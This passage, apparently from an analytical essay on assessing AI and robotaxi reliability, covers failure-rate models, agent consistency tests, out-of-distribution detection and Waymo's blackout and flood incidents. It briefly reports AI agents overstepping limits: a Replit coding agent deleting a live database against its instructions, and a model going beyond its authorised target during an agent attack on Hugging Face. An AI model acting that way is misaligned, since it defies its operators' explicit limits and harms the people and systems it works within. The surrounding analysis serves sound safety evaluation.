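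Finally, the developer can ask outsiders to devise the tests. Outsiders don't share the designers' assumptions, so they are the best source of conditions missing from the list. A traffic officer, for example, would probably have thought of the police traffic break that confused a Waymo car, because officers carry out such breaks. But outsiders choose cases for their interest, so their results again can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Developers also learn from the results, so an unfamiliar test may become an ordinary training exercise by its third year.

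### Summing over small cells of the input space

Some researchers have tried to turn perturbation tests into a proper failure rate. An early attempt was that of Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. Their model divides all possible inputs to a classifier into small cells and adds up the cells:

probability of misclassification = Σ (frequency of cell i) × (failure rate in cell i)

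They demonstrate it on points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes, as if they were red and green traffic lights. The smallest distance between two points of different classes is 0.004013 of the square's side. Cells slightly smaller than this should each have a single correct answer, so they use a width of 0.004, which gives 62,500 cells. They estimate each cell's frequency by smoothing the collected data into a continuous surface, then draw random points inside each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong.

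The sum is 0.49%. A plain average over the cells gives 0.30%, which is lower because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the border between the two classes, where inputs happen to be common. The model's advantage over tests that measure only how easily an attacker can fool a classifier is that it accounts for how often such inputs occur.

The reported precision is doubtful. The 97.5% upper bound is given as 0.4899%, almost the same as the estimate, but the paper's formula and listed variance give a bound of about 0.88%. The published figure is consistent with the formula only if the number listed as the variance is actually a standard deviation.

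The classifier's 1.8% error rate on ordinary test points is a larger puzzle. If those points follow the operational profile, as the model assumes of its data, then this rate already estimates the probability that the model is meant to calculate. On a second data set, with sparser data, the test error was 8% and the model's estimate was 0.83%. On a third, with dense data, they were 0.79% and 0.52%. Dong and colleagues take the low estimates as a sign that the classifiers withstand small changes to their inputs. Part of the gap may come from how the model treats cells that contain no data, which would be less reassuring.

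Nobody has recorded the right answer for an empty cell, so the researchers have the classifier label many random points in it and treat the majority label as correct. If the classifier is wrong about 90% of the cell, the method records a failure rate of 10%. The researchers acknowledge that trusting the majority label is a strong assumption when a classifier performs very badly in some regions, and they suggest asking people to label doubtful cells.

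An input that nobody listed is likely to fall in a cell far from all the collected data. The smoothed surface is close to zero there, so the cell gets almost no weight. If the classifier is confidently wrong there, the cell's estimated failure rate is also close to zero. Both errors make the system look better, and the product of weight and failure rate is smallest in the cells the assessor knows least about.

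The problem is worse for images, because even a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, has about 10²³⁶ possible versions. The researchers therefore compress the data to a few features and test only a sample of small regions around pictures they already have. The sum then omits any input outside those regions. They propose re-estimating the frequencies as new data arrive and watching for sudden changes, which would help once the new inputs had begun to appear.

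Later work keeps the sum but drops the tiny cells. Zhao and colleagues apply the sum to classes of traffic scenario that a person can name and argue about. *More Agents, More Reliable?* replaces the single estimate of each frequency with a range, so that a class absent from the log still gets some weight. Neither change gives the failure rate for a class the system has never encountered, so someone still has to test the system there.

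### The Princeton tests of AI agents

For AI agents, even the list of classes is hard to write, because users can ask for almost anything. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure how an agent's behaviour changes when the tester repeats or disturbs a task, instead of trying to estimate a probability of failure.

The Princeton team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two existing benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline and deals with a simulated customer. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. Each model attempted each task five times. The team also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of data and tools, and injected faults with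 a probability of 20% per call to a tool or service.

They calculate twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency (four) | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness (three) | How much accuracy remains after tool faults, changes of format, and rewording |
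| Predictability (three) | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher on tasks the agent gets right, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety (two) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are |

The overall score averages the first three groups. The researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The metrics are meant to separate reliability from accuracy. For outcome consistency, each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its five runs that succeed. Five successes or five failures score 1, and three successes out of five score 0.04. An agent that always solves the same 90% of tasks therefore gets a perfect score, while one with a 90% chance on every task gets about 0.71 on average. The score is informative, but an agent that gives the same wrong answer every time also gets a perfect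 score.

Over the two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but the overall reliability score improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Newer models' overall confidence matched their results more closely, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which answers were wrong, and some of the most recent were worse. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to approach a task.

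Most models scored near the maximum for handling faults, but the test may have been easier than a 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the injector itself retries a failed call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would then reach the agent as faults. An agent that made ten calls per task would encounter no faults in about 81% of tasks, so it could fail every task that had one and still keep about 81% of its original accuracy.

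Rewording caused more trouble. Most of the leading models coped with it on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA. The researchers' explanation is plausible. An airline agent has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage. On an open question, the same misreading can lead the agent to a different web search, and each later step builds on the mistake. If this is right, a test in a tightly structured setting will tend to overstate how reliable an agent will be in a looser one.

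The study doesn't show how often real users would cause such failures. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, including the typing errors and abbreviations, and nobody compared them with what customers type. The task sets are also small, so an agent that solved all 26 airline tasks could still fail on about 11% of similar ones.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge further limits to their study. They used two benchmarks and one supporting program for each, and a language model judged the safety breaches. They minimized the models' randomness where they could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in use. The format changes and tool faults they tested cover only a small part of what an agent will meet, and other researchers could reasonably choose different metrics.

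The researchers are more confident about past incidents. In 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. The researchers argue that tests of severe errors and of reworded instructions could have exposed the weakness before release. Such tests might have done so, but only if the tester had given the agent a database it could delete and a reason to access it, and that setup is easier to think of after reading about the incident.

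### Whether general capability is enough

A natural objection to this testing is that better models will make it unnecessary. People handle unfamiliar situations by working out what is going on, and a sufficiently capable system could do the same without a list of conditions.

The best evidence for this view comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation. It puts an AI agent into unfamiliar games without instructions, so the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up, compared with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the new model also needed fewer actions than the median human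 tester on 96% of levels. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the foundation calls the model "a meaningful step change", including in how it deals with novel environments.

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same benchmark. The difference came from the harness, the program that connects the model to the game. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness.

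In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described an effect similar to Astra's for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history. OpenAI fairly argues that a model shouldn't lose marks because a test discards its reasoning. But a customer who connects the model to a different harness may get performance closer to the lower score. A claim about how well a system handles novelty therefore has to name the whole system, including the harness.

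In answer to this objection, Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly reliable, but say that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder ones. Until models are perfectly accurate, it also matters how predictable their failures are, which accuracy doesn't measure. Two agents might each fail on 10% of tasks, but if one of them always fails on refunds, its operator can send refunds to a person. If the other fails on different tasks every day, its operator doesn't know which ones to send.

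The reply is convincing for agents that fail one time in ten, but it becomes less convincing as accuracy rises. An agent with a 99.9% chance of success on every task would score almost 1 for consistency, regardless of which tasks it failed. The study's newest models also predate Astra, so its results can't show whether reliability is still lagging behind. OpenAI reports one improvement, in a test based on its agents' attack on the software company Hugging Face in July. GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. But a developer wrote that test after a known incident, and the strength of the evidence from a result of zero depends on the number of attempts.

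A more basic reason for caution is that capability is most likely to help where the system can explore safely, see the result and try again, and many of the situations that worry an assessor allow none of these. An agent in a puzzle game can learn by trying things because a wrong move does little harm, but a robotaxi can't safely find out how deep floodwater is by driving into it.

With 30,000 clean trips and one future trip in 1,000 of a new kind, the earlier bound for untested demands was about 11 failures in 10,000, assuming the system always fails on the new kind. If Astra's scores were success rates in new situations, which they are not, a score of 62.7% would lower the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000, well above the limit of one, and a score of 99.9% would lower it to 1.01, almost exactly at the limit. The assessment would then depend on which harness the games had used and on whether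 skill at games carries over to snow. General capability is a good reason to expect a trial in the snow to go well, but the company would still have to run it.

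## Detecting unfamiliar situations and falling back safely

However many trials the company runs in the snow, its cars will eventually meet a situation that nobody tested. The outcome then depends on whether the car detects that the situation is unfamiliar and whether it has a safe fallback. An assessor can examine both before release, because a car has only a few ways to detect trouble and respond to it, whatever the situation.

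### Ways to flag an unfamiliar input

One method measures how far an input lies from the training data. The system reduces each input to a list of numbers, called features, and compares them with the features of the training examples. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, allows for features that vary together. For two features *x* and *y*, each expressed in standard deviations from its average, and with a correlation of ρ between them, the distance *d* is given by

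d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose that in the training data deep water appears mostly on slow roads, so that water depth and speed limit have a correlation of −0.8. A road that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 4.7 from the training mean. A road with the same water depth but a speed limit 1.5 standard deviations below average has a distance of only 1.6. The first distance is larger because the combination is unusual, even though neither value is unusual by itself. The method fails if the features don't capture what is new about a situation. A network trained to follow traffic may have no feature for a patrol car weaving across the lanes, so a police traffic break could look like an ordinary slow queue.

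Another method compares several models. The developer trains them on the same task from different random starting points, and the system flags any input on which they disagree. Training leads the models to similar answers on familiar inputs, but their answers often differ on unfamiliar ones. However, models trained only on dry roads may all mistake a sheet of water for smooth asphalt, and the system would then fail to flag it.

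The easiest signal to obtain is low confidence, because most classifiers already calculate a probability for each label. They usually give each label a score *s* and divide eˢ by the sum of eˢ over all labels. The probabilities of the available labels add up to one, so the classifier assigns no probability to "none of these". If a classifier has labels only for cars, lorries and buses, and a horse-drawn carriage gets scores of 6, 1 and 1, the classifier will label it a car with 98.7% confidence. Users can ask a language model how confident it is, but in the Princeton tests newer agents were no better than older ones at identifying which of their GAIA answers were wrong.

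Developers can also write separate rules, such as one that keeps cars off low-lying roads during a flood warning. An engineer can read and test a rule, and it doesn't share the learned system's mistakes. A rule can also use information that no single car has. One dark traffic light is unremarkable, but a hundred cars reporting dark lights within ten minutes suggest a power cut. But rules only cover conditions that somebody thought of in advance. The other methods might catch a condition that nobody listed, so it makes sense to use them alongside rules.

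### Missed detections and false alarms

The missed-detection rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector fails to flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that it flags by mistake. Making the detector more sensitive lowers the first and raises the second, so an assessor learns very little when a developer reports only one of them.

A safety monitor can have high overall accuracy and still miss a significant share of real dangers. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a monitor that makes 50,000 decisions in one set of conditions, with two false alarms and two missed dangers, so it is right 99.992% of the time. Those two misses are 10% of the dangers if only 20 decisions involved a real danger, but 0.1% if 2,000 did.

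The assessor also has to establish whether each of the monitor's decisions was correct. When the monitor lets the car continue, the assessor can often see what happened next. But when it makes the car brake, a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad explain that the assessor must then reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, usually in a simulator, and they don't model the resulting uncertainty about the labels. An error in the simulator can therefore cause a false alarm to be counted as a correct intervention.

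The larger difficulty is choosing the unfamiliar inputs for the test. As a hypothetical example, suppose a tester collects 1,000 strange road scenes, 900 with escaped animals and 100 with floods. The detector flags 99% of the animals and 20% of the floods, so it misses about 9% of the collection. If 90% of the strange scenes in use are floods and the rest are animals, it will miss about 72%. The test doesn't measure how well the detector handles kinds of scenes that aren't in the collection. Developers also tend to adjust a detector until it catches the examples they have, so it may respond to those examples rather than to unfamiliarity in general.

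A fairer test uses kinds of scene that the detector's developers have never seen. Even then, the sample size is the number of kinds, not the number of images, as it is when categories are withheld from training. An assessor should therefore report missed detections separately for each kind, and shouldn't assume that the average miss rate will apply to the next unfamiliar kind.

### Main system, checker and fallback

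In a common arrangement for driverless cars, the main system proposes a manoeuvre and a separate checker evaluates it. A selector then approves the manoeuvre, rejects it or switches to a fallback that brings the car to a low-risk state. The checker only has to recognise a bad plan, not drive well, so engineers can make it simpler than the main system and test it more thoroughly.

The benefit of a checker depends on how often it and the main system fail together. If the main system makes a dangerous proposal once in 10,000 decisions and the checker independently misses one in 100 of these, a dangerous proposal gets through once in a million decisions. But if a tenth of the dangerous proposals come from a cause that also blinds the checker, such as mud on a shared sensor, about 11 get through per million decisions.

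The designers also have to decide what the fallback does. A system that only gives advice can abstain if someone else then does the job. It has to report that it is abstaining. Otherwise, when a sepsis model gives no alert for an unusual patient, staff can't tell whether it has abstained or rated the risk as low. Handing over to a person on the spot works only if that person is ready. A distracted driver might need ten seconds to take over, and a car at 40 mph covers about 180 metres in that time. A robotaxi has no driver to hand over to.

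Robotaxi companies therefore rely on remote staff. A Waymo car that is unsure how to proceed contacts an operator, who advises it but does not take control, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). One operator can help many cars, but remote help works only if the network is up, an operator is free and the car can wait safely.

Waiting usually means stopping, which can itself be dangerous. A car that stops on a freeway may be hit from behind, and one that stops in a narrow street can block an ambulance. In March 2026, a Waymo car in Austin blocked an ambulance heading to the scene of a mass shooting, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). A long wait also drains the battery. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that idling Waymo cars ran out of charge during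 holiday gridlock that July and blocked traffic for hours. Similarly, a software agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some in the old database and some in the new one, so its fallback has to include undoing or finishing the job.

When a self-driving car can't complete a trip, it should reach a stable state that engineers call the "minimal risk condition". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that SAE J3016, the industry's standard on driving automation, should set a minimum for what counts as one. If a car waits for remote help by pausing in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, he thinks it arguably belongs in level 3, which covers systems that still need a person ready to take over, rather than level 4. An assessor who accepts this would count such a pause as a failure of the fallback, even if nobody hits the car.

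### What the fallback adds to the risk

Some invented numbers show how detection and fallback combine. Suppose that 0.1% of demands are novel. The detector misses 20% of these, and 10% of the missed cases cause harm. The fallback handles the other 80% and fails in 1% of them. If every failure of the fallback also counts as harm, the risk per demand is

0.001 × (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 0.000028

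Without a detector, 10% of all novel cases would cause harm and the risk would be 0.0001, so the safeguards remove nearly three-quarters of that risk.

Now suppose that a single event sends so many cases to the fallback at once that it fails half the time. The risk during the event is

0.001 × (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.00042

This is 15 times higher than before, and about four times higher than with no detector. It is also based on novel cases remaining as rare as usual, although an event that overloads the fallback will probably make them more common.

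| Situation | Harm per million demands |
|---|---|
| No detector or fallback | 100 |
| Detector and working fallback | 28 |
| The same, with false alarms on 1% of familiar demands | 128 |
| Detector and overloaded fallback, no false alarms | 420 |

The third row assumes that the fallback also fails in 1% of false alarms. Familiar demands are so much more common that there are about 12 false alarms for every correct one, and these false alarms cause more failures than the detector prevents. Those failures may be less serious, such as a blocked lane instead of a collision, which is one reason to sort failures by severity before adding them up.

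Improving the detector doesn't always help either. If it missed 10% of novel cases instead of 20%, the risk would fall from 28 to 19 per million with a working fallback but rise from 420 to 460 with an overloaded one. The risk would rise because the additional cases detected would go to a fallback that fails half the time, while only a tenth of missed cases cause harm.

Overload is a common-cause failure, in which one event affects several units or safeguards together. Suppose a city has 800 robotaxis, each of which needs remote help 1% of the time. If their needs are independent, about eight cars need help at any moment, and the chance that more than 20 do is below one in 10,000, so 20 remote operators would almost always be enough. But if a power cut leaves a quarter of the cars needing help at once, that is 200 cars, ten times the number of operators. Years of records from ordinary operation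 would show the fallback hardly ever failing, so the assessor has to estimate its failure rate separately for large events.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Traffic lights began to go dark around noon. Waymo's cars treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote operator a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the answer. This worked for the first few hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo started recalling cars to their depot because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, answers took longer, and some cars remained stopped at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

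Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, for a total of at least 53 hours. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this seems to confuse stops with cars. After over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the count doesn't measure how many cars got stuck at dark traffic lights.

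Waymo had published its first explanation a few days after the blackout, in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but a spike in their requests for confirmation had created a backlog. The company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. The cars could evidently manage most dark junctions, so many of the requests may have been false alarms. This is hard to check because, as Waymo told the commission, experts have to review each stop to establish whether the car needed help.

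SFCTA reports that the stationary cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation. At 5:46 pm, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was keeping a fire engine from an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

Waymo also had a hotline for first responders as a backup when a car got stuck, but the surge in requests slowed that down too, so the event that stopped the cars also made them hard to report. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency department called the hotline 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

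At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager took full responsibility for the gaps in communication. He said the company hadn't cancelled trips immediately because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. But Waymo had told the state commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for its rule-making. The company had already added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there would send fewer requests for help.

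Critics thought the problem went beyond traffic lights. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that a power cut was "not an edge case" because California has them all the time. Waymo called the situation a novel challenge. Cummings and Waymo are both partly right, since the designers had planned for a dark traffic light but apparently not for so many at once.

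Some experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo's explanation that there were too many requests fits the filing's timeline better, because the cars coped for about five hours before the backlog formed. Soon after the event, Smith suggested that poor management of the queue could also make delays much worse than a staff shortage alone would. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so operators might have to free them in a particular order. A system that treats each car's request separately could answer the car at the back first, while it is still blocked.

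Marking the blackout area should reduce the load in the next power cut. Cars will also cross more dark junctions on their own, and the 7,000 crossings are reasonable evidence that they can. The crossings are much weaker evidence that the cars could cope with an earthquake, which could damage roads and phone networks as well as traffic lights. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that the company could handle an earthquake, and Cummings wants backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

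Outsiders can't yet judge how large an event Waymo's fallback could withstand. KQED reports that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. Waymo replied that it could increase remote help to meet demand, but at the hearing it didn't say how many extra staff it had hired. According to SFCTA, Waymo also declined to say how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company at first refused to publish even the number of stops, telling the state commission on 9 January only that cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances". Waymo released the number of stops three weeks later.

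### The San Antonio flood and the storms that followed

The flood that led to the recall of 3,791 Waymo vehicles in 2026 involved a different failure. On 20 April, the current swept an empty Waymo car into Salado Creek in San Antonio, and crews recovered it four days later. Crews had already pulled another empty Waymo car out of high water in the city on 4 April, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

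That car had detected the water, and the obvious fallback was to stop before reaching it. Instead, it slowed down and drove in. It would still have scored full marks on a test that recorded only whether it detected the water. In the invented calculation, if the system carried on after every correct detection and did as much harm as after a missed one, the risk would return to 100 per million, the same as with no detector.

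Waymo's interim restrictions then failed in another way. The company relied partly on official alerts to monitor the weather. On 20 May, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before any flash-flood alert was issued, and an empty Waymo car got stuck. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that by the next day the company had suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, and that San Antonio had been closed since late April. Waymo did not answer a question from the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) about how a car would respond to a burst water main, which no weather alert would predict.

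A videographer for the newspaper was in another Waymo car during the storm and got stuck three times. The car first tried to pull over for safety and turned into a flooded church car park, and an agent had to reverse it out. It later drove into a flooded road at normal speed, and finally chose the deeper of two lanes under a bridge. This is one passenger's account, but it suggests more than one kind of failure. In the first incident, the fallback took the car into the water. The second looks like a missed detection, because a car that had recognised the flooded road would presumably have slowed down, as the San Antonio car did.

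A remedy for one kind of failure may do nothing for another. The San Antonio car had already detected the water, so a better water sensor wouldn't have saved it, and neither would more remote operators if the car didn't request help. In San Francisco, a detector that flagged more dark junctions would have lengthened a queue that was already too long. Each kind of failure also requires a different test. The assessor can test detection by showing the system unfamiliar scenes, and test the response by following what the car does after each correct detection. Testing capacity requires many cars to need help at once, while telephones and power are also failing. Koopman's proposal that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials would test capacity better than any number of single-car tests.

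Waymo can avoid some of these problems by keeping its cars off the road. On 18 November 2026, downtown San Francisco had its heaviest rain for that date since 1918. Waymo monitored the storm for hours and reduced its fleet, but didn't suspend service until after 11 am. At least five cars got stuck in flooded streets, and remote staff needed half an hour to move one into the right-hand lane, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Five days later, with more storms forecast, Waymo stopped service at 4 am, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

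Parking the fleet in advance requires no detector in the car and no remote operator, but it leaves passengers without a service. Smith told Transport Topics that robotaxis will eventually have to work in bad weather because everyone else does. Parking in advance also depends on a forecast, so it can't prepare the fleet for unpredicted events such as a substation fire.

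## Deciding on deployment when performance cannot be measured first

A company can test its self-driving cars in snow and rehearse its fallback procedure, and still not know how often the cars will fail in use when it has to decide whether to release them. The right decision depends on why the failure rate is unknown, because a month of cautious use would remove some kinds of uncertainty but barely reduce others.

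### Why nobody can measure performance first

Some harms are too rare to appear in any practical test. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven far enough in Atlanta to show a clear reduction in injury crashes, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), but the absence of serious crashes there could still have been luck.

A bank approves a card payment instantly but learns that it was fraudulent only when the customer reports the charge, days or weeks later. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls this gap a blind period and notes that in medicine it can last for years. During this period, banks use proxy monitoring, which means watching something available immediately, such as the mix of payments or the spread of the model's scores. Solozobov tested a combination of proxies on about 590,000 card transactions after deliberately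 introducing changes into the data. The proxies detected every change in the mix of inputs but missed the changes in which the inputs looked the same and their relation to fraud was different.

The test used one data set and artificial changes, but the blind spot follows from logic, because no statistic about the inputs can reveal a change that leaves the inputs the same. A fraudster who imitates ordinary customers is trying to produce this kind of change. Another common proxy estimates accuracy from the model's stated confidence. After such a change, it usually overestimates accuracy because the confidence is wrong too. Proxies also raise false alarms, since a new mix of payments may not reduce accuracy.

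Acting on a system's output can hide what would have happened otherwise, as when a safety monitor makes a car brake. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* cites work by Schwall and colleagues, who used data from public roads to reconstruct the paths that driverless cars would otherwise have taken. They also modelled how other road users might have responded, so their results depend on that model. Similarly, a lender never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid.

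Other conditions can't be staged, such as a blackout across a third of San Francisco to test robotaxis. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) had listed a large power cut and overloaded mobile networks among the events that could affect hundreds of cars at once. Waymo apparently found out how its fleet would behave in an outage that large only when one happened, in December 2025. War is even harder to test for, because an opponent tries to create conditions that the designers didn't expect. *Measuring Robustness*, a discussion card from a UK defence research project, notes that the general uncertainties are clear even when the specifics are not, and recommends simulating rare events and degraded inputs. Like other stress tests, such simulations can't provide a failure rate for a war that hasn't happened.

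Finally, a system may change faster than anyone can test it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* collected 648 reports of Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, covering three versions of the software. The cars drove an estimated 116 million miles in that time, or about 39 million per version on average. Even if a version drove that far without a death before Waymo replaced it, the rule of three would only put its death rate below about 8 per 100 million miles, seven times RAND's figure for human drivers.

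### Pressure to deploy anyway

Huge investments and political interest in driverless cars create "intense pressure to authorise their operation", according to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. Koopman (2023), in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told the US Congress that companies had significant incentives to cut corners on safety and that the technology might need another 5 to 25 years to mature.

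Companies also have little reason to publish evidence that might count against them. US rules require them to report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo volunteers its mileage, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

Regulators face pressure both to approve self-driving cars and to delay them. If they approve a car too early, they may have to answer for a particular death, but nobody can identify the people an earlier approval would have saved. In 2016, Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, asked how many lives the country might lose by waiting for perfect cars.

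### Whether beating the average driver is enough

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) tries to answer Rosekind's question. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled American road deaths in 500 possible futures. In one example, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They are about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more lives in the long term in every future that Kalra and Groves examined, and in most it also saved more in the near term.

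Most of this benefit comes from later improvement. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer had done 1% of the driving, they would have prevented about 37 of those deaths. The model's estimate reaches a million because it assumes cars improve faster when they drive more, so early release brings forward the much safer cars of the 2030s. The argument would be weaker if developers could learn as quickly from simulation or from cars with a safety driver.

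Kalra acknowledged that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right moment was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". She also said that nobody yet knew how to tell how safe a car was before wide use. (RAND discloses that her husband co-founded Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and states that he had no influence on the work.)

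Small safety improvements are especially hard to measure. If a car's death rate is 10% below the human rate, a company would need about 22 billion miles of driving to have even a 50% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that its car is safer. Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026), and would need about a century at that pace. So a regulator can't require proof of a 10% improvement before release. Someone has to predict the improvement from other evidence, the problem Koopman and Wagner address in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020).

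Koopman and Widen agree that a driverless car should be at least as safe as a human driver, but they don't think this is sufficient. Total deaths could fall by half while every remaining victim was a child getting on or off a school bus. They quote a similar example from another researcher, Goodall, in which driverless cars kill 1,000 fewer occupants and 100 more pedestrians. A company that releases cars early to learn from them also puts today's road users at risk for the benefit of future ones.

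A good average safety record can also be due to something other than the computer's driving. In another of their hypothetical cases, a new model is 10% safer than the average car only because every car of that model has automatic emergency braking, and it is more dangerous with the computer driving than with a person driving. The human baseline is just as easy to get wrong. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times as many deaths per mile as the safest, so a robotaxi that keeps to safe roads can beat the state average without driving well.

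AI systems can cause kinds of harm that people rarely cause. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed underneath a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi dragged the pedestrian 20 feet to the kerb, whereas a human driver would probably have stopped, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026). California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024. The fine and closure resemble the backlash that Kalra feared, although they didn't stop the rest of the industry.

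The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replies that a city should compare how often robotaxis make such new mistakes with how often they avoid human ones. That is a fair demand. Axios reports that Waymo's cars had 93% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers over more than 220 million miles, so they don't appear to have shifted injuries from occupants to pedestrians. The figure can't rule out a shift towards a smaller group, such as children near school buses.

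When a company doesn't publish its mileage, researchers can still compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does. A type that makes up a larger share of driverless crashes than of human ones deserves investigation, though driverless cars may still have fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, with a smaller reduction than for crashes overall.

People also disagree about which human an AI system should be compared with. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* discusses a crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school. After the child appeared, the car braked faster than a typical driver would have. Koopman compared the car with a careful driver, who would have seen the double-parked cars and children and slowed down beforehand.

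The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin compares Waymo's record to a medical trial that stops early because the treatment works so well, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*. The comparison fits the size of the effect, but a trial normally tests one treatment throughout, and Waymo's miles come from many versions of its software.

The human average therefore seems more useful as a condition for continuing deployment than for starting it. Waymo can show that it meets the condition for injuries, but a new company with a million miles of driving can't, and it shouldn't be able to rely on Waymo's record. Koopman and Widen's objections are a good reason to set separate limits for particular groups of victims as well as for the total.

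### Choosing between refusal and release

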